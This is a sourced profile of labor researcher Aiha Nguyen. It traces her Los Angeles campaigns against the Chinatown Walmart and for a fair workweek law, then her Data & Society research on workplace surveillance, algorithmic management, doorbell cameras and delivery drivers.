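# Aiha Nguyen: from labor campaigns in Los Angeles to Data & Society's Labor Futures program

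## Labor campaigns in Los Angeles: Walmart in Chinatown and retail work schedules

Aiha Nguyen is a labor researcher who directs the Labor Futures program at Data & Society, a US nonprofit research institute that studies the social effects of technology. Much of her writing is about how employers use data. In workplace surveillance, an employer, or someone acting for it, collects data about workers' activity, location, bodies or communications. In algorithmic management, software uses worker data to assign, time or rate work or to discipline workers, while human managers decide little or nothing. Nguyen came to both subjects from labor campaigning. Her work is worth reading largely because she spent years arguing with retailers over pay and hours before she wrote about their software.

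Nguyen holds a bachelor's and a master's degree from the University of California, Los Angeles, and has more than a decade of experience in community and worker advocacy, according to Data & Society's biography, *Aiha Nguyen*. Before joining Data & Society, she worked at the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy (LAANE) on job standards for retail, airport and other service workers, and on food access, safety and local government. LAANE does research and runs campaigns, often alongside unions. In June 2012 the Los Angeles Times, in *Wal-Mart, organized labor's battle of wills rages on*, called it "a think tank funded partly by labor". When Nguyen criticized a non-union grocer, she was therefore working for an organization with labor funding, and grocery unions had members' jobs at stake.

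Journalists described her in 2012 as a researcher and as a senior policy analyst at LAANE, and by April 2013 she was directing its grocery and retail project. She later appeared as director of the Shop Well L.A. Project in *Fair Scheduling On the Coasts*, a webinar by the Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP), a US anti-poverty research group. The slides are undated, but they list as bills several New York City scheduling proposals that became law in 2017, so the webinar probably took place no later than the spring of that year.

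### Walmart in Chinatown

In February 2012 news broke that Walmart would open a Neighborhood Market, a small store selling groceries and medicines, in Los Angeles's Chinatown. The store would be on the ground floor of Grand Plaza, a seniors' apartment building whose shop space had been empty for years. Virginia Parks, a University of Chicago professor who was writing a book on Walmart's move into cities, told the Los Angeles Times that using an existing building let the chain skip the long permitting process for new construction. A city ordinance that required a public review of superstores also didn't apply to a store that small. Over the next year and a half, opponents spent much of their effort trying to get a public review some other way.

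Lan's *No Walmart in Chinatown* (2016), a UCLA master's thesis, gives a detailed history of the campaign. Lan discloses having belonged to Chinatown Community for Equitable Development, a volunteer group that formed to fight the store, so the thesis is more reliable for its dates than for its judgments.

Nguyen published her first article against the store on the day the news came out. She wrote that the city's redevelopment agency had helped develop Grand Plaza and that the site had received more than $3 million in subsidies. She argued that the city therefore had a duty to make sure that the public got good jobs for its money and that the store did not harm nearby shops.

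The first attempt to stop Walmart went through the City Council. Ed Reyes, who represented Chinatown, proposed a temporary ban on permits for chain stores of 20,000 square feet or more in the neighborhood, and the council was to vote on March 23, 2012. On March 22 the Department of Building and Safety gave Walmart its final building permits. The council backed Reyes unanimously the next day, but the vote only told the city attorney to draft a ban, and Walmart already had its papers. When an emergency version came back in October it won ten votes, two short of the twelve it needed, as Capital & Main's *Walmart vs. Chinatown* reported. (Capital & Main is a progressive news site, formerly Frying Pan News. Nguyen wrote for it, and its coverage took the opponents' side.)

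The opponents also challenged the permits. The Asian Pacific American Labor Alliance (APALA), an organization of Asian American union members, filed an administrative appeal in late March with LAANE's help. City planning officials upheld the permits in December.

Then there were the courts. Accounts of the litigation differ, but Lan documents two suits, both against the City of Los Angeles:

- APALA and Local 770 of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), the grocery workers' union, filed the first on July 3, 2012. They argued that the city had failed to notify the public when it exempted the project from environmental review. Judge James Chalfant refused to halt construction in September and again in November, when he found no evidence of irreparable environmental harm.
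- APALA and the Southeast Asian Community Alliance, a Chinatown nonprofit, filed the second on April 4, 2013. They argued that the redevelopment agency's board should have voted on the project before the city issued any permit.

The second suit grew out of Nguyen's research. She and Chinatown residents had gone through "reams of city documents", according to Capital & Main's *Community Fights Walmart's Backdoor Chinatown Strategy*. She now said Grand Plaza had received about $7 million in subsidies, more than twice the minimum she had given a year earlier. The building also fell under the Chinatown Redevelopment Plan, and in her reading the plan's requirements for a hearing and an environmental review still applied to any new tenant. If she was right, it no longer mattered that Walmart was building nothing new. The argument was clever but awkward to press, because California had since dissolved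 its redevelopment agencies. Walmart and the local agency's legal successor filed briefs against it.

Sources disagree on whether LAANE was a plaintiff in the case. Capital & Main's *Community Groups Sue City Over Chinatown Walmart Permits* listed it among the groups suing, but both Lan and Capital & Main's longer report name only APALA and the Southeast Asian Community Alliance as plaintiffs. LAANE more likely supported the suit than joined it.

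Despite both suits, the store opened on September 13, 2013, with protesters outside. In November, police arrested 54 people at a sit-down protest there. On January 15, 2016, Walmart announced that it was closing 269 stores worldwide, 154 of them in the United States. The Chinatown store shut two days later, after 28 months. Because the closure was part of a global cut, it is hard to credit to the campaign.

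Nguyen had been arguing, in part, that Walmart made retail jobs worse in general. "They have been the leaders in reducing wages and making staff part-time," she told the Los Angeles Times. Steven Restivo, Walmart's director of community affairs, answered that the company paid above average in some markets and that unions had been "speaking from the same playbook for more than a decade". He said Walmart's full-time workers in California earned an average of $12.69 an hour. Capital & Main compared that with the research firm IBISWorld's estimate of $8.81 for Walmart associates. The two figures hardly conflict, because Restivo's leaves out the part-time workers who were half of Nguyen's complaint.

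Nguyen also disputed the claim by Walmart's representatives that Chinatown was "underserved". In the Asian American Writers' Workshop's *Wal-Mart in Los Angeles Chinatown*, she said that the existing markets sold the same meat, vegetables, dairy and dry goods, and that most had margins so small that any drop in sales would hurt them badly. Chinatown also had about nine pharmacies, and the new store would include one more.

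George Yu of the Chinatown Business Improvement District, a local business association, dismissed this. He said Chinatown had no full-service grocery and that its grocers sold specialties Walmart would never stock. "I doubt Wal-Mart will be selling fermented tofu," he told the Los Angeles Times. He also claimed that 99 percent of the community supported the store and that 99 percent of the opposition came from well outside the community.

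Yu's percentages are not credible. Lan found that most of the letters from small Chinatown businesses in the council's files favored the ban, and the president of Yu's own association had told the council in March 2012 that it backed Reyes's motion. Several Asian American nonprofits did write against the ban, but Walmart had given them money. One, the Asian Pacific Community Fund, mentioned a recent $75,000 grant in its letter. Still, some local people did want the store. Seniors from Grand Plaza told the council they wanted a grocery downstairs, and a student from a neighboring area wrote that nothing nearby was open when she got home at seven or eight in the evening.

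Yu had a better case on competition than on popularity. Sophia Cheng, an organizer against the store, told the Asian American Writers' Workshop that many shopkeepers understood they would not compete with Walmart directly. The fiercest opponents she met were elderly herbalists, whose goods Walmart did not sell. They feared rising rents and the loss of poorer residents, which was a different worry from Nguyen's. Lan's history of the store does not show whether either worry was justified, because Lan interviewed thirteen members of the opposition group and no one outside it, and did not measure changes in other shops' sales.

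The problems with part-time work that Nguyen complained about affected Martha Sellers, a Walmart cashier in nearby Paramount. After nine years she earned $13 an hour, slightly more than the average Restivo quoted, but her hours rose when the store was busy and then fell again, which a higher minimum wage would not have done much to fix. She told Capital & Main that her last paycheck had been $327 and that she still owed her landlord $700.

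### The campaign over work schedules

LAANE's next big retail campaign was about work hours. With the UCLA Labor Center, it launched a survey of retail workers, and it pressed the city for a fair workweek law, which requires employers to give advance notice of shifts and limits last-minute changes. After the law passed, LAANE wrote in an email to supporters that its grocery and retail team had worked toward it for five years under the leadership of UFCW Local 770. That dates the start to about 2017, close to when Nguyen presented the Los Angeles campaign in the CLASP webinar beside Saba Waheed, the Labor Center's research director. Nguyen's visible part in the campaign was in those early years, and it is impossible to say how much she contributed to the final law.

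The survey appeared in March 2018 as Shadduck-Hernandez, Waheed and Sharma's *Hour Crisis*. The Nguyen on its title page is Vina Nguyen, not Aiha Nguyen. Vina Nguyen was then a UCLA undergraduate, and the UCLA Labor Center introduces her in *Q&A with UCLA Student Researchers Vina Nguyen and Monica Macias*.

Students, workers and community partners collected 818 questionnaires from salespeople, cashiers, stockers and in-store food workers, all at large stores or at chains with three or more locations. This was not a random sample. The researchers mixed stratified sampling with taking whoever was available, then weighted the answers to match the census profile of the workforce. Weighting can correct for age or sex. It cannot correct for the chance that people with bad schedules are keener to fill in a survey about schedules, and one of the two organizations behind the survey was campaigning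 for a law. The exact percentages deserve some caution, then, but most of them are so large that a moderate bias would not change the picture:

- 84% had no set weekly schedule.
- 77% learned their schedule a week or less in advance.
- 64% had managers who changed the schedule after posting it.
- 44% could see their hours move by ten or more from one week to the next.
- 44% had worked a "clopening", which means closing the store at night and opening it the next morning.
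- About half wanted more hours, while 31% said that their store hired new people for shifts they would have taken.

Shadduck-Hernandez and colleagues put part of the blame on scheduling software. Stores had once set staffing by predicted sales. From the late 1990s, vendors sold systems that instead predicted customer traffic from the time of day, season, weather and sporting events, and matched workers' shifts to the forecast. Walmart was an early adopter, in 2007. These systems let stores pay for fewer idle hours, so workers lose pay when business is slow. Some versions also help managers keep workers below the thresholds for overtime pay or health insurance. The researchers did not think these effects were inevitable. They pointed to an experiment at the clothing chain Gap in which an app let part-timers trade shifts, and most of them felt more in control. LAANE approached this early form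 of algorithmic management as a matter of whether workers could pay rent and arrange childcare.

City Council members introduced a fair workweek measure in March 2019, but the pandemic delayed it. The council approved the ordinance 10–0 on November 22, 2022, and confirmed it a week later. By then, Nguyen had left for Data & Society. Royer and Steinman (2022), in *LA City Council passes ordinance providing schedule stability for retail workers*, quoted one sponsor who expected it to help almost 150,000 people, which is roughly the city's whole retail workforce. The law covers only retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide, so Scherwin's figure of about 70,000 workers, in *Key Points Employers Need to Know*, is more realistic.

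Kwon and Raman describe the law's rules in an appendix to their study of it. An employer must post schedules 14 days ahead. If it later moves a shift or adds more than 15 minutes, it owes the worker an extra hour's pay, and if it cuts a shift, it owes half pay for the lost time. It needs a worker's written consent to schedule shifts less than ten hours apart, and must pay time and a half for the second shift. Stores must offer spare hours to current staff before hiring, which addresses one of the complaints in *Hour Crisis*. The employer owes no extra pay when the worker asked for the change or volunteered to cover for an absent colleague. The law took effect on April 1, 2023, and employers faced fines from late September.

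Business groups had warned against the law. Stuart Waldman of the Valley Industry & Commerce Association said it would hurt more employees than it helped. When the measure was first proposed, he told Capital & Main that predictable schedules were "not realistic" because stores afraid of paying idle staff would schedule too few people.

The best test so far is Kwon and Raman's *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, in *Management Science*. They used the scheduling records of seven retail chains to compare workers in Los Angeles with workers elsewhere, before and after the law. Average notice rose by 1.31 days per shift, and the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. Not all of the remaining short-notice shifts are violations, because the researchers counted notice from the last edit to a shift, which could be a voluntary swap. They found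 no evidence of fewer hours, slower hiring, higher turnover, more part-time work or shorter opening times, contrary to most of what the law's critics predicted. But start times and weekly hours varied as much as before.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the findings. The city's minimum wage rose three months after the law took effect, although an earlier increase had not changed how much notice workers received. The records do not show whether workers received the extra pay they were due under the law. Kwon also discloses consulting income from suppliers to the retailers in the study, but none from the retailers.

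Surveys of workers give more favorable results. In *Unpredictable and Unstable*, Bruey, Soto and colleagues (2026) compared retail workers in the city with those in most of the rest of California. They estimate that the law reduced the share with less than two weeks' notice by 18 percentage points, close to Kwon and Raman's figure, and reduced on-call shifts by 22 points, canceled shifts by 17 and clopenings by 32. The data are self-reported. Los Angeles also started out worse than its comparison group, so some of the gain may be a return to normal. Workers were still as likely as before to have the timing of a shift changed. Los Angeles County has since passed a similar law for its unincorporated areas, in force from July 2025, but neither law covers fast-food workers.

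The ordinance makes employers pay for late schedule changes but does not require them to give a worker the same hours two weeks in a row, which helps explain why schedules did not become more stable. All seven chains in the *Management Science* study used the same commercial AI scheduling tool, which forecasts demand and drafts schedules three to four weeks ahead. Kwon and Raman report that none of the chains changed its algorithms or forecasting because of the law. They attribute the extra notice to managers, who edit the drafts by hand. The drafts still followed the expected flow of customers.

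## The move to Data & Society and the Labor Futures program

Nguyen moved to Data & Society in 2017. In February of that year, the institute was taking applications for a new post in New York, advertised in *Data & Society Seeks Labor Engagement Lead (NYC)*. The Org's directory entry, *Aiha N*, lists her as starting in 2017 as labor engagement lead and project lead. The entry is second-hand, but it fits both the advertisement and the CLASP webinar, where she was still speaking for LAANE. The earliest dated event with her in the new job is a discussion at the institute on September 19, 2018, about the journalist Sarah Kessler's book on the gig economy. MediaWell, a site of the Social Science Research Council, announced her participation.

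Data & Society advertised for a "bridge and translator" between researchers and people in civil society, industry and government. The new hire would organize meetings, keep track of academic work on labor and technology, represent the institute in public, and take outside groups' concerns back to the researchers, who might change what they studied as a result. The duties did not include original research. The institute wanted someone with deep connections in labor policy, which Nguyen had from her work in Los Angeles. She also had some background in technology. A note about her on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog lists an earlier report on how self-checkout machines affect jobs and public safety.

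Nguyen was soon writing as well as acting as a go-between. In February 2019 she published two explainers with Alexandra Mateescu, a researcher in the program. A Social Science Research Council entry for *The Constant Boss* (2021), Nguyen's report on workplace surveillance, already lists her as program director.

She almost certainly still holds that post. Data & Society's current biography, updated after her latest primer came out in spring 2026, lists her as director. She was still publishing on the program's subjects late that year. In *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, published in Tech Policy Press on November 23, McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) asked the incoming Congress to take up the AI economy, including the practice of paying workers to film their tasks so that companies can train robots.

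### From gig platforms to AI

Data & Society worked on labor before Nguyen joined. The program's web page, *Labor Futures*, lists a primer on employment discrimination and worker scoring from October 2014 and a one-day meeting on platform work in September 2015. Alex Rosenblat, a Data & Society researcher, was writing about how Uber manages drivers through its app. In *Alexandra Mateescu on Workers’ Experience of Technology, Worker Power, and Finding Hope*, an interview with Siegel Family Endowment, the foundation behind her fellowship, Mateescu says a major reason for forming the program was to challenge the promise that gig platforms let workers be their own bosses.

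Data & Society's research on surveillance also predated Nguyen. An early project on the future of work produced a paper on workplace surveillance, and in 2016 three of the institute's affiliates published a law review article on how well the law restrains it. The biography accurately says that she "expanded" this research. The program's 2018 report was still about platform workers, in ride-hailing, care and cleaning, but the explainers of February 2019 also covered ordinary employers. One of them, Mateescu and Nguyen's *Workplace Monitoring & Surveillance* (2019), appeared under the program's longer early name, Social Instabilities in Labor Futures.

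Data & Society then turned to AI at work. According to its *Beyond the Hype*, one of its first inquiries into the subject concerned New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of AI hiring tools. The institute released two studies of the law, and the work won a "Best Paper" award in 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Data & Society doesn't say who wrote the winning work, and nothing connects the award to Nguyen. Her own part in the turn to AI is a multi-year inquiry into how generative AI affects work, which produced primers in December 2024 and spring 2026. The institute also announced a new project for 2026 that compares AI's effects across industries.

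Mateescu told Siegel Family Endowment that many employers treat the gig economy as an "aspirational template", and that employers often try tools of surveillance and control in low-status jobs before the tools spread to other jobs. The second claim is stronger than the first. Walmart was using scheduling software on ordinary employees before the gig platforms took off, so some practices that seem to have spread from gig work are older than it. But shop workers did meet the software early, which fits Mateescu's second claim and is a good reason for a program about the future of work to spend so much time on cashiers and home care aides.

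The program's stated aims have changed more than its subjects. In 2017 Data & Society wanted to make sure that technology did not worsen inequality or discrimination, especially for low-income workers. It planned to inform decision-makers about the "trade-offs" of algorithmic control and to help technology companies improve their internal practices. Data & Society now begins its page by stating that AI "must be addressed as a labor issue". It promises to create ways for workers to shape the technology they work with, and no longer mentions helping companies reform themselves. It has kept its 2017 aim of moving journalists and officials away from both the fear that robots are taking everyone's jobs and the dream of maximum productivity.

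Mateescu describes a more gradual change than the director's background in labor campaigns might suggest. In her account, the staff worked out over the years what they could do for unions and other worker groups. "Research in itself does not effect change," she said.

### How the program works

Most of the program's research is qualitative. Staff interview workers, do fieldwork, and run workshops where workers, union staff and academics share what they have learned. Staff ask what data an employer collects and how the employer uses it to make decisions, and workers often can't answer because nobody has told them.

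Asking workers has changed what the researchers pay attention to. Mateescu says workers often bring up timekeeping software, an old and dull technology that, in her account, is behind a lot of wage theft. A researcher who started from what vendors were advertising would probably miss it.

*Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, a 2026 primer by Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, drew on a different group of informants. In mid-2025, the three held 15 interviews with 21 experts in fields from warehousing and call centers to journalism and health care. In October they presented their framework to a working group of interviewees and other researchers. People from the Amazon Labor Union, the Service Employees International Union and two advocacy groups commented on the draft, including Tim Newman of TechEquity Collaborative, apparently the same Newman who later co-wrote the robotics article.

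The interviewees were labor and civil society leaders, policy experts and researchers with ties to workers, a sensible group to ask what worries unions. But Mateescu and colleagues also asked what was driving the adoption of AI. For that question, it is a real weakness that they describe no interviews with the employers who buy the systems or the companies that sell them. They also drew on published research and news reports, which helps but doesn't replace asking a hospital or a retailer why it bought a system.

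The institute also shares the program's research with officials. In May 2023 the White House science office asked for information on automated surveillance and management of workers, and on June 21 Data & Society submitted its *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request* (2023). Because the comment was submitted under the institute's name, it is better evidence of how the institute uses the program's work than of Nguyen's own advising.

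Its best argument is that surveillance and algorithmic management are separate practices and need separate remedies. Human supervisors can do harm with surveillance data, and software can manage people without collecting any data about them. One of its examples is retail scheduling software, which runs on customer and weather data, so a strict privacy law for workers would not change the schedules.

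The comment also uses the institute's interviews with home care workers. Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, requires electronic verification that care visits take place, usually through a tracking app. Workers must log tasks as they do them or stay inside an area the app tracks by GPS, and they often lose pay or receive it late because of small mistakes. The workers interviewed said the app made them feel under suspicion. The institute argued that federal agencies could address many such harms under existing laws.

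That advice depended on agencies that wanted to enforce those laws. By 2026 Mateescu and colleagues were describing staff purges and sweeping repeals of workplace rules at several of these agencies. Mateescu now talks about making teaching materials and providing other practical help for workers and their organizations, work that does not depend on a sympathetic administration in Washington.

### Nguyen's collaborators

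Mateescu is Nguyen's most frequent co-author and worked with her on both 2019 explainers and both AI primers. She trained as an anthropologist and then worked as a cashier, nanny, call center worker and tutor. She has been at Data & Society longer than Nguyen, having joined as a research assistant in 2014, according to The Org's *Alexandra Claudia Mateescu*. With the researcher Julia Ticona, she studied women's gig work on care platforms when most of the debate was about male-dominated ride-hailing. *Challenging Worker Datafication* (Mateescu, 2023), which she wrote on her own, covers what workers can do about data collection, including data rights, outright bans on some kinds of collection, union bargaining and gathering data for themselves. Her long experience of fieldwork complements Nguyen's knowledge of campaigns and policy.

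Eve Zelickson wrote the program's report on doorbell cameras and delivery workers with Nguyen. Zelickson was then a research analyst in the program, according to Data & Society's notes for an event about the report. She had a degree in science, technology and society from Brown University and had worked on an EU-funded project about whether decentralized technology could support a sharing economy that puts workers first.

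Sanjay Pinto, the third author of the 2026 primer, is an affiliate of the institute, not a staff member. He has worked with the Worker Institute at Cornell University's labor school, and before the primer he studied AI in fashion modeling with Mateescu and Zoë West. Brands may now use a digital copy of a model instead of paying the model for another day's work. The study gave the program a case in which employers want data about workers' own faces and bodies.

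Anuli Akanegbu's *(404) Job Not Found* (2026), a study of AI training for Black workers in Atlanta, found that "AI literacy" and similar terms work as gatekeeping buzzwords, hiding that these workers are still shut out of good jobs.

### Who pays for it

The funders that Data & Society discloses for its labor work are foundations and nonprofits. The Open Society Foundations supported the early project on the future of work. The 2017 job advertisement names the Kellogg Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Workers Lab, and Mateescu and colleagues say Kellogg and Ford partly funded the 2026 primer. Siegel Family Endowment has supported Mateescu through a research fellowship since 2024.

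Unlike LAANE, the program has no union among these funders. That does not make it neutral, and it makes little claim to be. The Workers Lab exists to "build power for working people", according to Data & Society's notes for a panel with Nguyen and the Lab's chief executive, Carmen Rojas.

### Public roles

That panel, on financial technology and low-wage workers, was typical of her early years in the job. In another talk, she and Rosenblat questioned the historian Louis Hyman about the origins of temporary work, which he traces to business decisions made well before the digital revolution. The recordings' notes give no dates, but she is listed in both as labor engagement lead, so the talks took place before she became director.

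Nguyen and Murali Shanmugavelan later moderated a Data & Society podcast on gig work outside rich countries, which included the experiences of platform workers from Bangladesh and Brazil. The events newsletter Gary's Guide listed her and the Yale professor Julian Posada for "What is Work Worth?", a free public talk on generative AI at The Greene Space in New York on May 6, 2025. She was also an external evaluator for the Social Science Research Council's 2022 Just Tech Fellowship. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has a profile of her on its website, with no event or date attached.

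According to her Data & Society biography, Nguyen has advised members of Congress, state governments, city regulators, the United Nations and the European Commission. The biography is the only source for this, and it includes no dates, names or subjects. An earlier version doesn't mention advising, so some of the work may be recent. She may well have done all of it, since officials often take advice in private meetings that leave no record, but it is unclear whether she briefed a committee's staff for months or joined a single call.

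There is firmer evidence that other people take her research to lawmakers. In October 2023 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) quoted *The Constant Boss* in testimony on AI and the workforce, using her explanation that low-wage and hourly workers face so much monitoring because their tasks are easy to measure.

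## Reports on the surveillance of workers

Nguyen's first publications on surveillance at Data & Society were the two explainers she wrote with Mateescu in February 2019. Both are short guides that draw mainly on other people's research and on news reports. One of them, *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, which the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Management* later cited, gave the practice five features:

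- Employers use technology to collect a great deal of data about workers.
- Managers or software respond to the data in real time.
- Software makes decisions, either alone or with some human involvement.
- Ratings and other metrics replace a supervisor's evaluation.
- Nudges and penalties steer workers indirectly.

Ride-hailing has all five. The app tracks the driver's phone, offers the next trip within seconds and sets the fare. Passengers' star ratings replace a supervisor's evaluation, bonuses encourage the driver to work longer, and a driver can lose the job over a low rating. According to *Selling the Self* (2025), such systems coordinate hiring, firing, evaluation and discipline on labor platforms. Human Rights Watch (2025) studied seven gig companies in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash and Amazon Flex, and found that six assign jobs and set pay with algorithms whose rules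 are opaque to workers.

The other explainer, *Workplace Monitoring & Surveillance*, identifies four trends, which APO, an Australian library of policy research, lists in its summary:

- Prediction and flagging tools guess what workers will do, or pick out behavior for a manager to look into.
- Employers collect biometric and health data, such as fingerprints or heart rates.
- Remote monitoring and time-tracking let employers follow people who work out of sight, for instance by logging keystrokes.
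- Gamification, which turns work into a contest with scores and rankings, goes together with algorithmic management in the last category.

That last category treats algorithmic management as a kind of surveillance, whereas Data & Society's 2023 comment to the White House distinguished between the two.

### From sensor to discipline

For *The Constant Boss* (2021), Nguyen interviewed workers, unions, worker organizations, privacy groups and privacy scholars. She focused on low-wage and hourly jobs, which people debating data privacy had mostly ignored. Interviews like these can show how monitoring works and how it affects people, but not how common it is. She found that monitoring sped up work, made jobs less secure, shifted costs and risks from employers to workers, and worsened racial profiling.

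Nguyen later wrote an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review with Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a group that supports worker organizing. It gives the clearest example of how this happens by describing a day in the life of Rina, who inspects outgoing packages at an Amazon warehouse. Sensors in her ID card let her through the door and then track her around the building. At her station, scanners on the conveyor belt measure her pace. She has to inspect 1,800 items an hour, or one every two seconds.

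Amazon turns these signals into a number called "time off task". Unscheduled breaks, including trips to the bathroom, add to the total. Time spent waiting for work also counts, so Rina has to ask for another task if fewer packages come down the belt. Too much time off task can lead to discipline or dismissal.

The waiting rule is an example of what Nguyen means by shifting risk. A slow belt is a problem with the flow of orders, which Rina can't control, and an employer would ordinarily absorb the cost. Under the rule, she has to find other work or risk her job. The Los Angeles retailers did something similar when they cut shifts on quiet days.

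Nguyen and Negrón also describe Walmart employees who were told to check inventory with an app and had to install it on their own phones. The app needed constant access to the camera and location, and it kept sending information to the company after work unless the employee remembered to turn it off.

The claim about race is harder to judge. Nguyen and Negrón connect it to the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gave most private-sector employees the right to unionize but left out farm and domestic workers, who were mostly people of color. They argue that gig companies now exclude many of the same groups by classifying them as contractors. In Britain, the think tank IPPR reached a related conclusion in *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance*. This supports the view that surveillance falls unequally by race, but it does not show that the software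 itself singles people out by race.

In *The Constant Boss*, Nguyen mainly proposes that policymakers give data protections to workers, not just consumers. Consent means much less at work because a worker who refuses to carry a scanner may lose the job, while a shopper who dislikes a store's data policy can usually go elsewhere. Workers could also use the data themselves. Time records can help prove wage theft, and a log of scans might show that a manager's reason for firing someone was false.

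She also asks policymakers to look beyond bias and discrimination. The bias audits that New York City requires for AI hiring tools compare how a tool treats different groups. A similar audit of Rina's quota of 1,800 items an hour might find nothing wrong, since everyone at her station could face the same quota and the same risk of injury.

This second point is stronger than the first. According to *Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, researchers mostly blame the harms of these systems on "information asymmetries", meaning employers know far more than workers do. That explanation fits the Walmart app, whose users may not have known what it was sending, but it fits Rina's case badly because she already knows what Amazon counts and what happens if she falls behind. Giving her a copy of her scan records would not slow the belt.

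### Employers' reasons for monitoring

Employers usually justify surveillance on grounds of productivity, loss prevention and security, according to a literature review for the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The reviewers accept that surveillance can also help with safety and training, but conclude that a disproportionate amount of it is meant to control workers and raise output. Supporters of surveillance also argue that software judges people more objectively than a supervisor does.

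The best evidence on how monitoring affects performance comes from Ravid and colleagues (2023), who combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that it increases stress. People had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive.

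This result is also hard to reconcile with Nguyen's finding that monitoring makes people work faster, which should raise output at least somewhere. An average across many kinds of work can hide gains in jobs like Rina's, where the work is repetitive and easy to count. Faster work may also be worse work. For *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) studied nine Reddit forums and interviewed ten workers, who reported stress, lower productivity and more risk of discipline. They quote a description of how this happens in warehouses, deliveries and call centers. Employers compare each worker's speed with the average and discipline the slow ones. Workers then neglect quality and safety to improve their times, which raises the average that everyone has to meet. People who post about surveillance on Reddit are probably unhappier with it than most, but this process would explain how monitoring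 could speed up work without improving it.

Safety is a better reason in principle, because some monitoring may well prevent accidents. Amazon gave safety as its reason for wanting cameras in delivery vehicles. But a camera that catches dangerous driving doesn't change the delivery schedule that encourages it. *Data Laws at Work* cites studies in which algorithmic quotas pushed people to work fast enough to cause serious injuries. *Workplace Privacy*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, also links monitoring software to a faster pace of work, injuries and mental health problems. An employer that cites safety should therefore have to show that its quotas are not making the work more dangerous.

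Later evidence supports Nguyen's claim that workers don't know where their data goes. In *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator describes tests of nine widely used monitoring apps, including Hubstaff, Deputy and When I Work. All nine shared identifying details such as names and email addresses with outside companies, in ways the vendors did not clearly disclose to workers. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), the apps also sent online activity, such as IP addresses and browsing data, to 145 outside domains, including one belonging to the Russian search company Yandex. Three could track a worker's precise location off the clock, much like the Walmart app Nguyen had described years earlier. The tests don't show what employers or the outside companies do with the data.

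### Customers as supervisors

In *At the Digital Doorstep*, Nguyen and Zelickson (2022) examined surveillance of workers by customers rather than employers. They interviewed delivery drivers and owners of video doorbells across the United States, concentrating on Amazon's Ring doorbells and on Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver packages in their own cars as independent contractors. They argue that customers who buy the cameras for security end up supervising the drivers.

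They call this "boss behavior" and divide it into monitoring, instruction and punishment. Nguyen gave examples in Marketplace's *What the era of “doorbell surveillance” means for delivery drivers* (2022). One woman who was expecting a delivery checked her app at least three to five times a day and then watched the driver at work. Other customers told drivers to put packages in the garage or the trunk of a car. Another reported a driver to the retailer for treating a package with "disrespect". Some posted footage on neighborhood sites or YouTube, and some went to the police.

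In 2023, more than 2,600 police and fire departments had special access to Neighbors, Ring's social platform, according to The Markup's *How to Protect Your Packages and Your Ethics* (2023). Officers who signed up received users' posts by email, so a customer who meant only to complain to neighbors about a driver could also bring that driver to the attention of the police.

Drivers began putting packages down more gently and pointing out to the camera where they had left them. Some waved without knowing whether anyone was home, and one apologized to the camera after knocking something over. Black drivers told the researchers that neighbors watched them more because of their race. Flex drivers work in unmarked cars and often don't know the area, so a suspicious customer can be dangerous. One driver met a homeowner holding a gun.

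But drivers also liked having the cameras. They worked alone, and footage could protect them if a customer attacked them or accused them of stealing. Nguyen and Zelickson had written in *State Efforts to Curb Porch Theft has Another Potential Victim* (2021) that drivers often come under suspicion when a package disappears. Breen notes in *Report Reveals Controversy Surrounding Video Doorbells* that most drivers' objection was to public shaming. One driver asked why customers didn't simply report a problem to Amazon.

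Nguyen and Zelickson point out that customers see only one stop on a long route. A driver may not have time to hide a package and leave a note, even if that seems like a small thing to ask, and a bad rating can still affect the driver's future work. This is a good answer to the objection that people are entitled to watch their own porches. 9to5Mac's *Doorbell cameras raise privacy questions and threaten gig workers, says report* (2022) also called it reasonable for drivers to lose work if they throw packages or damage property.

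Amazon benefits from the arrangement in two ways. Retailers used to pay for supervision and theft prevention, but now customers pay Amazon for the doorbell and a subscription and do the watching themselves, as Nguyen and Zelickson point out in a passage that Vice quotes. Amazon also gets closely supervised drivers while maintaining that they are not its employees. The National Employment Law Project's *Delivering Precarity* (2025) found Amazon Flex recruiting in more than 260 US metropolitan areas and estimated that it probably had hundreds of thousands of active drivers.

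Data & Society overstates its findings when it describes managing workers as the cameras' "primary use in practice", because interviews with some owners can't establish that. When The Markup analyzed about a million posts on Neighbors, the recurring subjects were package theft, car break-ins and burglaries. Owners may often watch drivers without posting about it, so the posts can't show which use is more common, but security is plainly a large part of why owners use the cameras.

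Ben Stickle, a criminologist at Middle Tennessee State University, reviewed 67 videos of package thefts and concluded that the cameras did not deter the thieves, since many looked straight into the lens. The videos show that cameras fail to stop some thieves, but they can't show that cameras don't deter theft, because the sample leaves out anyone who saw a camera and walked away. Stickle advises keeping deliveries out of sight or locked away, which would also reduce the supervision of drivers.

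Nguyen's two proposals here were modest, and neither would give a driver a way to challenge a bad rating. She asked customers to notice when a phone alert was prompting them to judge a worker, and to think about who benefits. She also wanted labor advocates to join debates about neighborhood surveillance.

### Control without personal data

On October 8, 2025, Data & Society published *The “Privacy” Trap*, a policy brief by Minsu Longiaru, Wilneida Negrón, Brian J. Chen, Nguyen, Seema N. Patel and Dana Calacci. It warns of a way around the data protections Nguyen had been asking for, in which employers can use "privacy-preserving" AI to control workers while complying with privacy law. The brief was a joint project with Coworker and PowerSwitch Action.

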